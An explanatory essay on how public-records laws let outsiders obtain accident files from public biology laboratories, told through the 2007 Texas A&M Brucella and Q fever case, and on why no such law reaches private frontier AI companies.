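# Finding out what went wrong inside a laboratory: public-records access to public biology labs and the missing equivalent at private AI companies

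## What a public-records request needs in order to work

Public-records laws give people outside government a right to demand documents that government bodies hold, and in the United States they are one way the public finds out about accidents in biology laboratories. In 2007 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group in Austin, Texas, used its state's law to obtain files on Texas A&M, a state university. According to *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), a news item from the American Veterinary Medical Association, the files showed that a laboratory worker had been exposed to Brucella bacteria the year before, and the university told the federal regulator only after the group had asked. No public-records law lets anyone make the same demand of a private AI company. A journalist can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the file on an accident during model training, but the company can ignore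 the request, and no court will order it to reply.

### The federal law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law that Congress passed in 1966, applies to agencies. The act, as published in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, defines an agency as an executive or military department, a corporation that the government owns or controls, an independent regulator, or any other establishment in the executive branch. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts 117 such bodies in fiscal year 2025. The definition does not mention state governments or private companies.

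Anyone may file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, regardless of citizenship or motive, although intelligence agencies must refuse requests from foreign governments. The requester must follow the agency's published procedure and "reasonably" describe the records, which in practice means well enough for staff to search for them. Fees depend partly on the requester's purpose. An agency may charge a commercial requester for search, review and copying, but may charge a journalist only for copying beyond the first hundred pages. It must waive or reduce the fee when disclosure would add significantly to public understanding of what the government does and the request is not mainly commercial.

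The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and can usually take up to ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as a need to collect files from a field office. This deadline applies only to the decision. The act requires the agency to release the records "promptly" but doesn't set a number of days. A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to rule. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester can go straight to court, though a judge can give the agency more time in exceptional circumstances.

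In court, the agency must justify what it withheld. The judge reviews the matter afresh, may read the disputed documents in private, and can order their release, award legal costs, and punish a disobedient official for contempt. The agency must often file a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the exemption claimed for it, so even a requester who loses may learn which documents exist.

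FOIA has nine exemptions, or grounds on which an agency may withhold a record. An agency may use one only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Even then, it must release any part of the record that it can separate from the exempt part. Four of the nine matter most for laboratories and AI companies.

| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Where it is likely to come up | Share of all exemptions cited, fiscal 2025 |
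|---|---|---|---|
| 1, national security | Defence or foreign-policy secrets that the government has properly classified | Work at defence laboratories | 0.21% |
| 3, other statutes | Material that another federal law requires the agency to keep back, or for which it sets criteria | Reports that Congress has made confidential | 7.11% |
| 4, confidential business information | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the agency | Papers that a company gave to a regulator | 0.68% |
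| 5, internal deliberation | Memos within or between agencies that a litigant could not obtain | Drafts and advice from before a decision | 6.03% |

The small shares should not reassure anyone seeking a laboratory's files, because government-wide totals do not show how often Exemption 4 blocks a request about a company's safety record. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60 per cent of all FOIA requests in 2025, and the exemptions that agencies cite most often protect personal privacy and police methods.

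The same caution applies to waiting times, although the trend is clear enough. The Department of Justice reported an average wait of 49 days for a simple request and 94 days for an appeal. The backlog grew by 27 per cent in a year, to 339,671 requests. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, reports that FOIA staff at Health and Human Services, the parent of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), fell by 18 per cent while the backlog rose by 45 per cent. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees work on dangerous animal and plant pathogens, lost 20 per cent of its FOIA staff, and its backlog rose by 42 per cent.

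When agencies reached a decision on the documents themselves, they released at least some of the records in 94 per cent of cases, but all of them in only 19 per cent.

### State laws

FOIA does not cover state universities, so an outsider seeking records from one needs that state's public-records law. The fifty state laws differ in almost every practical detail. Clark (2026), in *State Public Records Laws*, an overview for the National Conference of State Legislatures, notes that they generally cover both state and local government, and that the definition of a "public body" or "agency" determines where coverage ends.

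Most states let anyone request public records. Texas allows requests for any reason or use, according to *Status of requester*, a state-by-state guide for journalists from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Alabama, Delaware, Tennessee and Virginia limit the right to their own residents or citizens, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's restriction in 2013. But in Alabama and Virginia a local person may file on an outsider's behalf, and Virginia also accepts requests from newspapers that circulate in the state and stations that broadcast there.

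In May 2025, eight states gave agencies three days or less to answer a public-records request, and eleven set no time limit, according to Ballotpedia's *Request response times by state*.

Texas has an unusual safeguard. A federal agency makes the first decision on its own exemptions, but a Texas body that wants to withhold something generally cannot decide alone, according to Katy ISD's *Open Records*, a school district's guide to the state's law. It has ten business days to ask the state's Attorney General for a ruling. The Attorney General then has 45 business days to rule, with a possible extension of ten, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. If the body refuses to ask for a ruling, or to release what the Attorney General has found to be public, the requester can sue to compel release. MuckRock, a site that helps people file requests, reproduces this provision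 on its page *Texas, USA*.

### Biosafety committees, select agents and frontier developers

Public-records laws give people access to files, but other rules determine whether those files contain anything about an accident. In biology, this depends mainly on two rules.

An institutional biosafety committee reviews an institution's work with recombinant or otherwise hazardous biological material. These committees date back to guidelines issued in 1976 by the NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, and there are now thousands of them, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). Their minutes contain useful details. For example, Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) lists a project on virulence genes in group B strep, with its registration number, its containment level, confirmation that the staff had finished their training, and the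 committee's decision to approve it with edits.

The NIH requires institutions to post online the approved minutes of biosafety committee meetings held on or after 1 June 2025, and it publishes the committees' membership lists itself (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). Institutions may black out sensitive or proprietary details but not the lead scientist's name (UCLA, 2025). Older minutes remain available on request.

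A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health, so the US government registers and inspects its holders through a programme run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. At the time of the Texas A&M case, the rules required a laboratory to report an infection immediately and file a formal report within seven days, or face fines of up to $750,000, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. When the CDC halted the Texas laboratory's work, a CDC spokesman said the list of agents there was not public because of security concerns, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

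The AI counterpart of the public biology lab is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define frontier developers by the amount of computation used in training, and reserve the heaviest duties for those above a certain revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

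### Four conditions

A public-records request about an accident depends on four things. Someone must have had a duty to record what happened. The body that holds the record must be subject to a public-records law. An outsider must know enough to ask for the record. And a court must be able to enforce the request. Even if a request meets all four conditions, the body may redact entire pages under the law's exemptions.

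The duty to make a record is the easiest requirement to overlook, because records laws presuppose it. They open existing documents and do not oblige an agency to write new ones. In one ruling that Clark collects, New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the state health department did not have to create a document to satisfy a request. A New Jersey court likewise rejected what it saw as a demand for research and analysis. Nearly 30 per cent of the federal requests that agencies closed in 2025 ended with a finding of "no records", but that figure includes both events that nobody wrote down and requests that went to the wrong office, so it does not show how often a missing duty was the cause. Documents sometimes exist without such a duty, but the requester then depends on staff happening to have written something down. Texas A&M, for example, did not file a report that the select agent rules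 required, and the university's own e-mails revealed the omission.

Whether the law covers the holder is where biology laboratories and AI companies part most sharply.

| Who runs the laboratory | Does a public-records law cover it? | What an outsider can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Yes, FOIA | The laboratory's own files, less exemptions |
| State university | Yes, the state's law | The university's own files, less exemptions; posted committee minutes |
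| Private university | Generally no | Posted committee minutes if NIH rules apply; reports that it filed with an agency |
| Biotech firm | No | Papers that it filed with an agency, less confidential business information |
| AI company | No | Papers that it filed with an agency, less exemptions |

Federal money does not by itself make a private body subject to FOIA, since courts have held that a grant does not turn its recipient into an agency. More narrowly, FOIA does cover an agency's files when a contractor stores them on the agency's behalf. Columbia, a private university, has posted its biosafety committee's minutes for June 2025, which outsiders can read even though they have no right to the rest of its files. A duty to publish can therefore apply to an institution that is not subject to records requests.

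A public-records law can also exclude certain records held by an agency it otherwise covers. Critical safety incident reports under SB 53 go to a California state office that is subject to the state's Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts the reports from that act. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, the exemption also covers certain reports by employees and summaries of companies' own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

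Requesters need to know enough to describe what they want, which is partly a legal requirement. Wisconsin's law, for instance, treats a request as insufficient if it has no reasonable limit on subject or period. Federal agencies closed only 1.2 per cent of requests in 2025 as not reasonably described, but that figure leaves out people who never asked because they didn't know anything had happened. With accidents, this is more common than a badly described request. Posted minutes help because someone who has seen a project's registration number and its lead scientist's name can ask for that project's file and any related incident reports.

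Enforcement varies more between states than the federal procedure would suggest. Some states provide only for a court order, others add civil or criminal penalties, and some laws mention no penalty, as Clark notes. Kentucky residents, a category that includes news organisations, have an enforceable right to records. Other people may ask, and an agency may agree, but they cannot enforce the request if it refuses. Anyone who asks an AI company for its accident files is in much the same position.

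## How an outsider obtains accident records from a public laboratory

An outsider who wants the file on a laboratory accident has to decide which body to ask and what to request, make the request, contest any refusal, and compare the records received with those of other bodies. The Sunshine Project did all of this at Texas A&M, beginning in October 2006. After its requests exposed two unreported accidents, the CDC stopped the university's work on select agents, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. A federal official called it the largest fine ever for breaking the select agent rules, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

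### Choosing whom to ask

CIDRAP News reported that the Sunshine Project looked into Texas A&M while reviewing laboratories that wanted to host a planned national biodefence facility. A watchdog that has heard of no accident can use such a list to ask every institution on it the same questions. The biosafety committee rosters that NIH publishes provide a longer list.

Several bodies may hold papers on the same accident, and the obstacles differ from one to the next.

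| Holder | What it may hold | Law that applies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State university | E-mails, injury reports, committee minutes, letters to and from regulators | State public-records law | State exemptions, such as the one in Texas for the location of dangerous agents |
| State health department | Doctors' reports of an infection | State public-records law | Patient privacy |
| NIH, as funder | Reports of accidents with recombinant material | FOIA | Delay, and no report if the work fell outside NIH's rules |
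| CDC or Department of Agriculture, as regulator | Accident notifications, inspection reports, suspension orders | FOIA | A secrecy law for select agents |
| Inspector general of Health and Human Services | Penalties and the allegations behind them | None needed for the list it publishes | Entries that omit the institution's name |

Laboratories must report accidents with select agents to their regulator, but the regulator is usually the wrong place to request those reports. The U.S. Code section *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* forbids federal agencies to release several kinds of select agent record under FOIA. The ban covers laboratories' registrations, the national database of who holds which agent, descriptions of a site's security measures, and any notification that an agent has escaped or gone missing. For these notifications the ban is total, so the CDC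 cannot release even a redacted copy.

Inspection reports are less protected from disclosure. An agency must withhold the parts that identify a site or its biological agents only if it decides that releasing them would endanger public health or safety.

The ban applies to four federal departments, to any federal agency that holds select agents itself, and to agencies that receive the protected information from them or from the laboratories they fund. It does not apply to state bodies, so a state university's own copy of an accident notification falls under state law. A requester may therefore have more success with a state university than with a federal laboratory that works on the same pathogen. Federal agencies may still release statistics and summaries. The statute does not authorize them to withhold anything from Congress or its committees, so a legislative aide can ask for papers that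 a journalist cannot get.

It is hard to say how often the statute blocks requests. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, a page in a database of FOIA denials from 2008 and 2009, lists 25 claims, 20 of them by Health and Human Services. The page covers only the clause on security measures, and any such count misses people who knew about the ban and didn't ask.

### Choosing the documents

A biosafety committee's minutes are the easiest documents to get, because the duty to provide them does not depend on a public-records law. Section IV-B-2-a-(7) of the NIH Guidelines requires an institution to make all its committee's minutes available to the public "upon request". The institution must also provide, on request, any documents it has exchanged with funding agencies that those agencies would have to disclose.

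In *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, Patterson (2004), who directed the responsible NIH office at the time, explained how to apply the clause on public access to minutes. She read "the public" as all people and entities, wherever they are. An institution could charge enough to cover its costs but could not use charges to deter requests, and it generally could not require people to travel to a reading room. State institutions could follow their own state's disclosure procedure unless state law prevented them from providing the minutes at all.

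Under the clause, outsiders had to write to each institution separately. U.S. Right to Know, a watchdog group, has done so for years, and its *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes* collects 547 pages from Washington State University, 620 from the University of California, Davis (some dating back to 2005), and 244 from the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston.

Institutions must now post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, which spares outsiders that work. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* requires them to post the minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and staff have made any permitted redactions, and to keep them online for at least five years. For every project, the minutes must include the section of the guidelines that applies, as well as the containment conditions and confirmation of staff training that appear in Michigan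 State's minutes. Institutions may not black out the lead scientist's name or anything already widely available elsewhere, such as the names of committee members or the agents used in published research.

Some institutions had relied on WCG, a company that provides biosafety committee services, to post their minutes on WCG's website. Doyle (2026), in *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website*, told WCG's clients that NIH does not accept this and that each institution must post the minutes on its own site. Since December 2025, institutions have also had to give NIH the web address when they register their committees.

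The rule covers only research under the NIH Guidelines, which means work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) told its committee that it does not have to post anything about other research. A university may therefore never post anything about an accident with an unmodified pathogen.

Texas A&M's own minutes are among the fuller ones. At the meeting of 27 August 2025, which Texas A&M University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2025) records, the committee considered three incidents:

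- In a high-containment animal laboratory, a technician who was cleaning up after an influenza study in bulls caught a halter on the cord of a powered respirator, which slipped out of place for a moment.
- During surgery to infect a pig, researchers did not wear the right protective equipment, and staff also reported unsuitable use of it outside the laboratory.
- A researcher working alone pricked her thumb with a needle that had touched a mouse infected with a weakened, genetically modified strain of the bacterium *Borrelia hermsii*.

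The minutes give the date of each report and the university's response. The researcher with the needle injury took an antibiotic for seven days, and her laboratory changed its training. The biosafety officer notified NIH the next day and had to send a final report within 30 days. The committee also postponed a decision on one project because it wanted to know exactly which coronavirus spike proteins the scientists would receive.

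The minutes also omit the names of the injured researcher and the heads of the three laboratories, as well as the project numbers for the incidents. They identify the pathogen in the pig surgery only by its risk group. An item headed "IBC Investigative Subcommittee Update" has no text beneath it, so a reader cannot tell what the subcommittee was investigating. The minutes count but do not list the 132 submissions the chair approved outside the meeting. The university supplied the whole account of the accidents, including the judgement that the technician had run a negligible risk.

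An accident can also take two months to appear online. For example, the committee did not approve its 24 June minutes until its August meeting.

Some institutions publish less. Minutes from Nova Southeastern University (2025), a private university that the posting rule also covers, record a six-to-none vote on a project about the effects of fluoride and related pollutants on tooth development. The entry has nothing after "Discussion". At Virginia Tech, university lawyers review minutes before staff post them.

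Texas A&M's account of the needle injury gives the date and the organism, and it mentions two reports to NIH. Those details are enough for an outsider to request copies of the reports from the university under Texas law and from NIH under FOIA.

In 2007 the decisive documents at Texas A&M were e-mails. The Sunshine Project had asked for accident reports, laboratory paperwork and revised procedures, but the only records it received about the infections were a few staff e-mails. If it had asked only for "incident reports", the university might have accurately replied that none existed. It is safer to ask for e-mails too, and to specify the people likely to have written them, such as the biosafety officer, the head of the laboratory and the chairs of the committee.

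### Asking, and contesting a refusal

*The Public Information Act*, a guide from TEES, an engineering agency in the Texas A&M system, lists requesters' rights in Texas. A requester can inspect records, usually free of charge, or pay for copies after receiving an itemised estimate. If the agency asks the state's Attorney General for permission to withhold something, it must send the requester a copy of the letter, redacted if necessary. The letter shows which exemptions the agency claims, and the requester can send the Attorney General comments on them.

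In a well-aimed request to Texas Tech University, a state university, the requester asked for the full proposal for one Army-funded study of toxin mixtures, its safety protocols, the minutes of every safety committee that had discussed it, and a list of all projects in the same research programme. The list would have supplied subjects for later requests.

The Sunshine Project needed a ruling from the Texas Attorney General in its effort to get records from Texas A&M. According to that ruling, *OR2007-01189* (31 January 2007), the university acknowledged that it had missed the deadline for requesting one. Under Texas law, the records were therefore presumed public. The university could overcome that presumption only with a compelling reason, such as another law that made the information confidential or harm to someone else's interests.

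The university still had one strong argument for withholding records, that the Texas Homeland Security Act makes the specific location of certain biological agents confidential. The Attorney General's office let it withhold some passages on that ground but ordered it to release others that described in general terms what the laboratories contained. The ruling does not identify the research, so it may not be the one that led to the release of the Brucella e-mails, which the group received ten weeks later.

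Under the procedure set out in the 2007 letter, the university could not ask the Attorney General to reconsider a ruling. If it disagreed, it had to sue within 30 days. If it neither complied nor sued, the requester could sue and also complain to a local prosecutor. A requester who disagreed with the ruling could also sue.

Another Texas ruling helps predict which secrecy claims will succeed. In return for funding, Texas Tech had promised the Army to keep everything about the toxin study confidential. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2005-04168* (2005) held that a public body cannot use a contract to avoid the state's records law, and that FOIA's exemptions do not apply to records held by a state university. But the office let Texas Tech withhold the substance of research that might have commercial value, and it accepted the university's word that the value existed.

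A requester asked the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center for nine categories of records about research on ricin, a plant toxin, and the university had no records in two of them. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2007-16407* (2007) allowed the university to withhold some details of security, research and the toxin's location, but rejected broader claims to secrecy. The ruling also mentions police reports, alarm logs, security assessments and an incident response plan, so later requesters can use it to find out which documents exist.

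The Attorney General does not always side with the requester. In 2015 at least 40 people asked Texas A&M for the care logs and health records of cats and dogs used in research. The university refused, citing veterinarian-patient confidentiality, and the Attorney General agreed, according to the Freedom of Information Foundation of Texas.

### Comparing one body's records with another's

Late on 10 April 2007, Texas A&M released the first e-mails. According to *Student Gets Brucella During Bioweapons Experiment* (Ross, 2007), they concerned a student who had caught Brucella on 9 February 2006 while cleaning an aerosol chamber, a metal container in which laboratory animals breathe in airborne bacteria. She was ill for months. Edward Hammond, the Sunshine Project's director, said the e-mails indicated that officials had discussed their duty to report the infection but had not reported it. The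 university reported it to the federal government on the day it released the e-mails, 14 months late.

CDC inspectors visited the university from 16 to 18 April, and on 20 April the agency ordered it to stop work on Brucella, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association.

The group kept asking, and on 25 June it received documents about a second accident. The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)* (2007) reports that on 3 April 2006 a hospital telephoned the head of a laboratory and the university's biosafety officer to say that three of the laboratory's workers had tested positive for Q fever, a disease caused by another select agent, *Coxiella burnetii*. The day after the group received the documents, CDC officials told the Dallas Morning News (2007) that they still had no paperwork on the case.

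Outsiders had to compare the university's files with the CDC's to see that the reporting rule had been broken.

| Record | Brucella, February 2006 | Q fever, April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| University e-mails | Show the infection and, according to Hammond, a discussion of the duty to report | Show the hospital's call |
| University incident reports | None produced | None produced |
| University's report to the CDC | April 2007 | None by 26 June 2007 |

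On 30 June the CDC suspended all select agent work at the university. A spokesman told CIDRAP News that the agency had never given a laboratory such a broad order. The university's interim president replied that none of the three workers with positive tests had fallen ill, and that the university had thought it only had to report confirmed illnesses.

The Sunshine Project called the three Q fever cases infections, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes the workers as exposed but not ill. Either way, the university's defence could not cover the student with Brucella, who had a diagnosed illness. The interim president conceded that the university should have reported her case sooner.

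The CDC then sent 18 investigators, who spent 23 to 27 July at the university. Their 21-page report, dated 31 August, went to the Sunshine Project and the Dallas Morning News, and both posted it on 4 September. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), the investigators found that scientists had run *Brucella* experiments without CDC approval, that three vials of a select agent were missing, and that unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times. AVMA adds that 17 per cent of the staff who had been in laboratories working on *Coxiella* had raised antibody levels. It does not give the number of people tested, so it is unclear whether the figure includes anyone beyond the three known cases.

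The requests had uncovered two accidents, but only inspectors with the power to enter the buildings and count the vials could establish how badly the laboratories were run.

The university first offered to pay $10,000, and most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The statute allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation for an institution. The inspector general's office counted more than a dozen violations, though the university disputed that number. A dozen violations at the maximum rate would have brought a fine of $6 million.

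Even the penalty is worth checking against a second source. The university announced it on 20 February 2008, but HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the inspector general's list, dates it 16 August 2008 and names the institution only as "A Texas University", so a search for Texas A&M would miss it. The entry does list allegations, including failure to report exposures and failure to investigate whether three workers' raised antibody levels came from their work. The list also carries a general note that parties who settled had denied liability.

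Reporters can make the same comparison across institutions. KentWired's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show* describes injury and safety reports in which six Texas universities recorded a handful of select agent infections in five years. It also gives the CDC's count of 15 exposure incidents since 2006. The first figure is for infections and the second is for exposures, so the difference does not prove that any university hid a case.

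### Where the method fails

When an institution says it has no records of an accident, a requester can't easily tell whether that is true. The Sunshine Project received no revised procedure from Texas A&M, but the Dallas Morning News reported that documents indicated a change in the procedure for disinfecting the chamber, which suggests that someone had at least discussed a new one. A requester who finds a mention like that can ask for the specific record next.

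Minutes can omit an accident that the committee's leaders know about. After the hospital's call, the biosafety officer told the co-chairs of the biosafety committee, yet the Sunshine Project found no mention of Q fever in the committee's minutes. One co-chair was the professor responsible for the student who had caught Brucella. Minutes from other institutions were more useful. In July 2007 the group used them to publish details of nine accidents, four of which had exposed workers, at other high-containment laboratories. It presumed that many more had gone unnoticed but had no way to count them.

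Delay was a bigger problem than redaction at Texas A&M. The group began filing requests in October 2006 and received the Q fever papers about eight months later. By then, nearly 15 months had passed since the hospital's call, and the CDC had not known to investigate. Several requests were still unanswered in June 2007.

The released records may leave out details about the people involved. The university did not disclose the student's name, and the Q fever records contained nothing about how the three workers had been exposed or what treatment they received. Some of these omissions protect patients and are reasonable. But if a university classes papers about an injured student as student records under federal law, the Attorney General's office will not review what the university removes from them.

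### What made the Texas A&M case work

The duty to make a record was the weakest of the four conditions. Federal rules required the university to report both accidents promptly, but it reported neither on time. The evidence survived because a hospital ran tests and telephoned the results, and staff then wrote to each other about them.

A state university held the records, so Texas public-records law covered its e-mails. The CDC could not have supplied the evidence, because it had no report of either accident until the group inquired, and federal law would have stopped it from releasing one.

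The group knew enough to ask because it was working through a list of competing laboratories and knew how they operated. It could recognise that records were missing because it knew that a biosafety committee should have minutes and that an infection should have been reported to the CDC. The first discovery also gave it reason to press its other requests to the same university.

The Texas Attorney General could order the university to release records, and state law carried civil and criminal penalties for hiding them. The CDC could then close the laboratories and, with the inspector general, impose penalties that the records law could not. Hammond doubted that the $1 million settlement would deter other institutions and thought the publicity had been the greater penalty. By the time the university announced the settlement, the Sunshine Project had suspended its operations.

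## Why the same request fails at a private company

A public-records request to a private frontier developer fails because no public-records law applies to the company. An outsider could send it much the same letter that the Sunshine Project sent to Texas A&M, asking for incident reports, staff messages about a particular training run, and any procedure changed afterwards. Some of those records probably exist, because engineers log what their systems do and write to each other when something breaks, and the outsider could describe them well enough for an employee to find them.

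A private company can refuse a records request without giving a reason, whereas a public university has to name an exemption and, in Texas, usually has to persuade the Attorney General. The company files no Vaughn index and no letter to the Attorney General, so the requester doesn't learn whether a file exists. Suing under FOIA would not help, because a federal court can order disclosure only if an agency has improperly withheld agency records, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). A private company is not an agency, and the files it holds are not agency records.

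### What counts as an agency

FOIA builds on the definition of an agency in the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), an older law about how federal bodies make rules and decisions. That definition covers "each authority of the Government of the United States" except Congress, the courts and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia. FOIA adds departments, government corporations, regulators and the Executive Office of the President, as FOIA Wiki's *Entities Subject to FOIA* explains. But the Supreme Court has held that the definition does not cover the Office of the President, so the notes Henry Kissinger made of his telephone calls as national security adviser were not agency records when he made them.

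The only term in the list that might describe a company is "Government controlled corporation". When Congress amended the definition in 1974, the conference committee wrote that it did not intend to include corporations that receive federal money but have no federal charter and are not under federal control. Its example was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which is largely federally funded. A frontier developer funded by investors and customers is even further from the definition.

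Regulation does not amount to control either. The Supreme Court has said that a grant does not turn a private body's acts into the government's without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". A state or federal law requiring an AI company to report accidents or admit inspectors twice a year would fall well short of that level of supervision.

### Why public money and a right to inspect were not enough

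The day-to-day supervision standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), in which the requesters had far stronger grounds than anyone requesting records from an AI company.

In 1959 a group of private doctors and scientists set up a study of five treatments for diabetes. It followed more than 1,000 patients at 12 clinics for five to eight years, and federal grants of about $15 million paid for all of it. In 1970 the group reported that patients who took the drug tolbutamide were more likely to die of heart disease than patients on the other treatments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the study when it proposed warning labels. An association of doctors who doubted the findings asked the researchers for the raw data, more than 55 million records, but they declined. The association then asked the federal health department for the data under FOIA, and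 sued when the department refused.

The doctors argued that the government had paid for the data and supervised the study, that the department had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of it, and that a regulator had acted on the results. The Court rejected all three arguments by seven votes to two.

On funding, the majority reasoned that Congress had deliberately kept grant recipients out of the definition of "agency", so it would make no sense for the same grant and supervision to turn their files into "agency records".

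On the right to inspect, the Court held that FOIA applies to records an agency has obtained and "not to records which merely could have been obtained". FOIA does not oblige an agency to create records, and the majority thought that ordering the department to collect the data would amount to requiring that. The majority also worried about scale, because tax, securities and workplace safety laws give the government access to an enormous number of private papers, and the institute that had funded the diabetes study had about 18,000 other research grants outstanding.

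As for the regulator's reliance on the study, that was irrelevant unless an agency had first created or obtained the data.

The majority found further support in Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information "obtained from a person". Congress wrote no matching exemption for business information that stayed in private hands, and the majority concluded that Congress had seen no need for one because FOIA did not reach such information.

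The case also shows that an agency can change a record's status just by copying it. The institute had hired the Biometric Society, a private body, to assess the study. The society's reviewers looked at some of the raw data but gave the institute only a report. The report was an agency record, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes in its guidance on the case, but the underlying data were not. When the FDA audited the study and copied a small sample of the data, that sample became available to the doctors. Similarly, if a government hired an outside evaluator to read an AI company's logs and received only the conclusions, an outsider could request the conclusions but not the logs.

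Congress softened the result in 1998 for some data from grant-funded research, but a company that takes no grant is unaffected.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented. He would have asked how much a record mattered to the public's understanding of government, and how close the link was between the agency and the record. To judge the link, he would have looked at who prompted the record's creation, who paid for it, and how far the government supervised and controlled it. He thought secrecy did as much harm in private organisations that serve agencies as in the agencies themselves. But he also wrote that the public has no interest under FOIA in a record that only explains the workings of a private body. Even under his test, an outsider seeking an AI company's accident file would have to show both that the file mattered to understanding what the government did, for instance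 because an agency had relied on it, and that the agency had treated it as part of its own regulatory work.

Nine years later *Tax Analysts* turned the rule into a two-part test. A publisher of tax news wanted copies of court rulings that the Justice Department had received as a party to tax cases. The department objected that courts are not agencies and that the rulings were already public. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the publisher. A document is an agency record, whoever wrote it, if an agency created or obtained it and controlled it at the time of the request. Control means that the document came to the agency in the legitimate course of its official duties. The agency has the burden of showing that something is not an agency record.

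Someone investigating an AI company may be unable to get an accident report from the company but able to request the same report from a regulator that has a copy, subject to any exemptions that apply.

### When a private body counts as a public one

The Sunshine Project used Texas law, whose definition is wider than FOIA's and covers any part of an organisation that is "supported in whole or in part by public funds". In May 2008 Jim Jenkins, a Houston-area resident, relied on those words to ask the Greater Houston Partnership for a list of the cheques it had written in 2007. The partnership was a private body much like a chamber of commerce, and the city of Houston paid it for services such as recruiting trips for executives. The Attorney General and two courts agreed that the partnership was covered.

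In *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton* (2015), the Supreme Court of Texas reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. The majority read "supported" to mean "sustained", so that the law covers only a private body that could not do the same or similar work without public money. Otherwise, it reasoned, a firm that sold paper to one state office would have to open its files. The city's payments made up less than 8 per cent of the partnership's revenue, and it would have carried on without them. The dissenting justices would have covered a private body that receives public money to underwrite its activities in pursuit of an aim it shares with the government.

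An AI company would fail the majority's test, and it would also fail the dissenters' unless it received a subsidy. The majority's test may still cover a single division if public money sustains it. But the Texas statute defines "public funds" as money from the state or its subdivisions, so a division sustained by federal defence contracts would not qualify.

Texas law goes further than *Forsham* in one respect. It treats information as public if a private party holds it for a governmental body that has a right of access, even if the body has never used that right. If a state university hired an AI company to run a system and the contract entitled the university to the logs, an outsider could ask the university for them. The law would not cover the company's records of its own research.

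Other states use a test of several factors to decide whether a private body is the "functional equivalent" of a public agency. Connecticut's courts took the test from federal cases and applied it to Woodstock Academy, a school run by a private corporation. According to a report by the Connecticut General Assembly (2020), the courts found that the academy met all four factors and rejected its argument that its private status decided the question. Washington's courts borrowed the test from Connecticut.

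The most recent Washington ruling, the state Supreme Court's *Horvath v. DBIA Servs* (2025), shows how far the test can extend. DBIA Services is a private nonprofit that manages an improvement district in downtown Seattle, where property owners pay a compulsory charge for cleaning, security and marketing. Steve Horvath, who lives in the district and pays the charge, wanted to know what DBIA's staff earned. The judges found two factors in his favour and two against, and broke the tie by deciding that exempting DBIA would frustrate the goal of open government. Justice Madsen disagreed. She saw DBIA as an ordinary contractor and noted that private guards are not police.

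In 2017, the same court had reached the opposite conclusion about the nonprofit that runs Seattle's Woodland Park Zoo, ruling that public-records law did not cover it. The funding factor was inconclusive and the other three weighed against coverage, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center.

| Factor | DBIA Services | Woodland Park Zoo | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
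| Does it perform a government function? | Yes, such as sanitation and public safety | No | No, when it trains a model to sell |
| Does public money fund it? | Yes, about 93 per cent | Inconclusive | Little, and mostly payment for services |
| Does government control it day to day? | No | No | No, since safety rules count as regulation |
| Did government create it? | No | No | No |
| Outcome | Covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

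The last column is inferred from the test, since neither Washington ruling concerned an AI company. Government contracts do not change the answer much, because the Washington court treats ordinary fees for services as a sign that a body is private. The tie-breaker would not help either. Horvath wanted to know how a body that spent money from a compulsory public charge paid its staff, whereas a file on a training accident is mainly evidence about the company.

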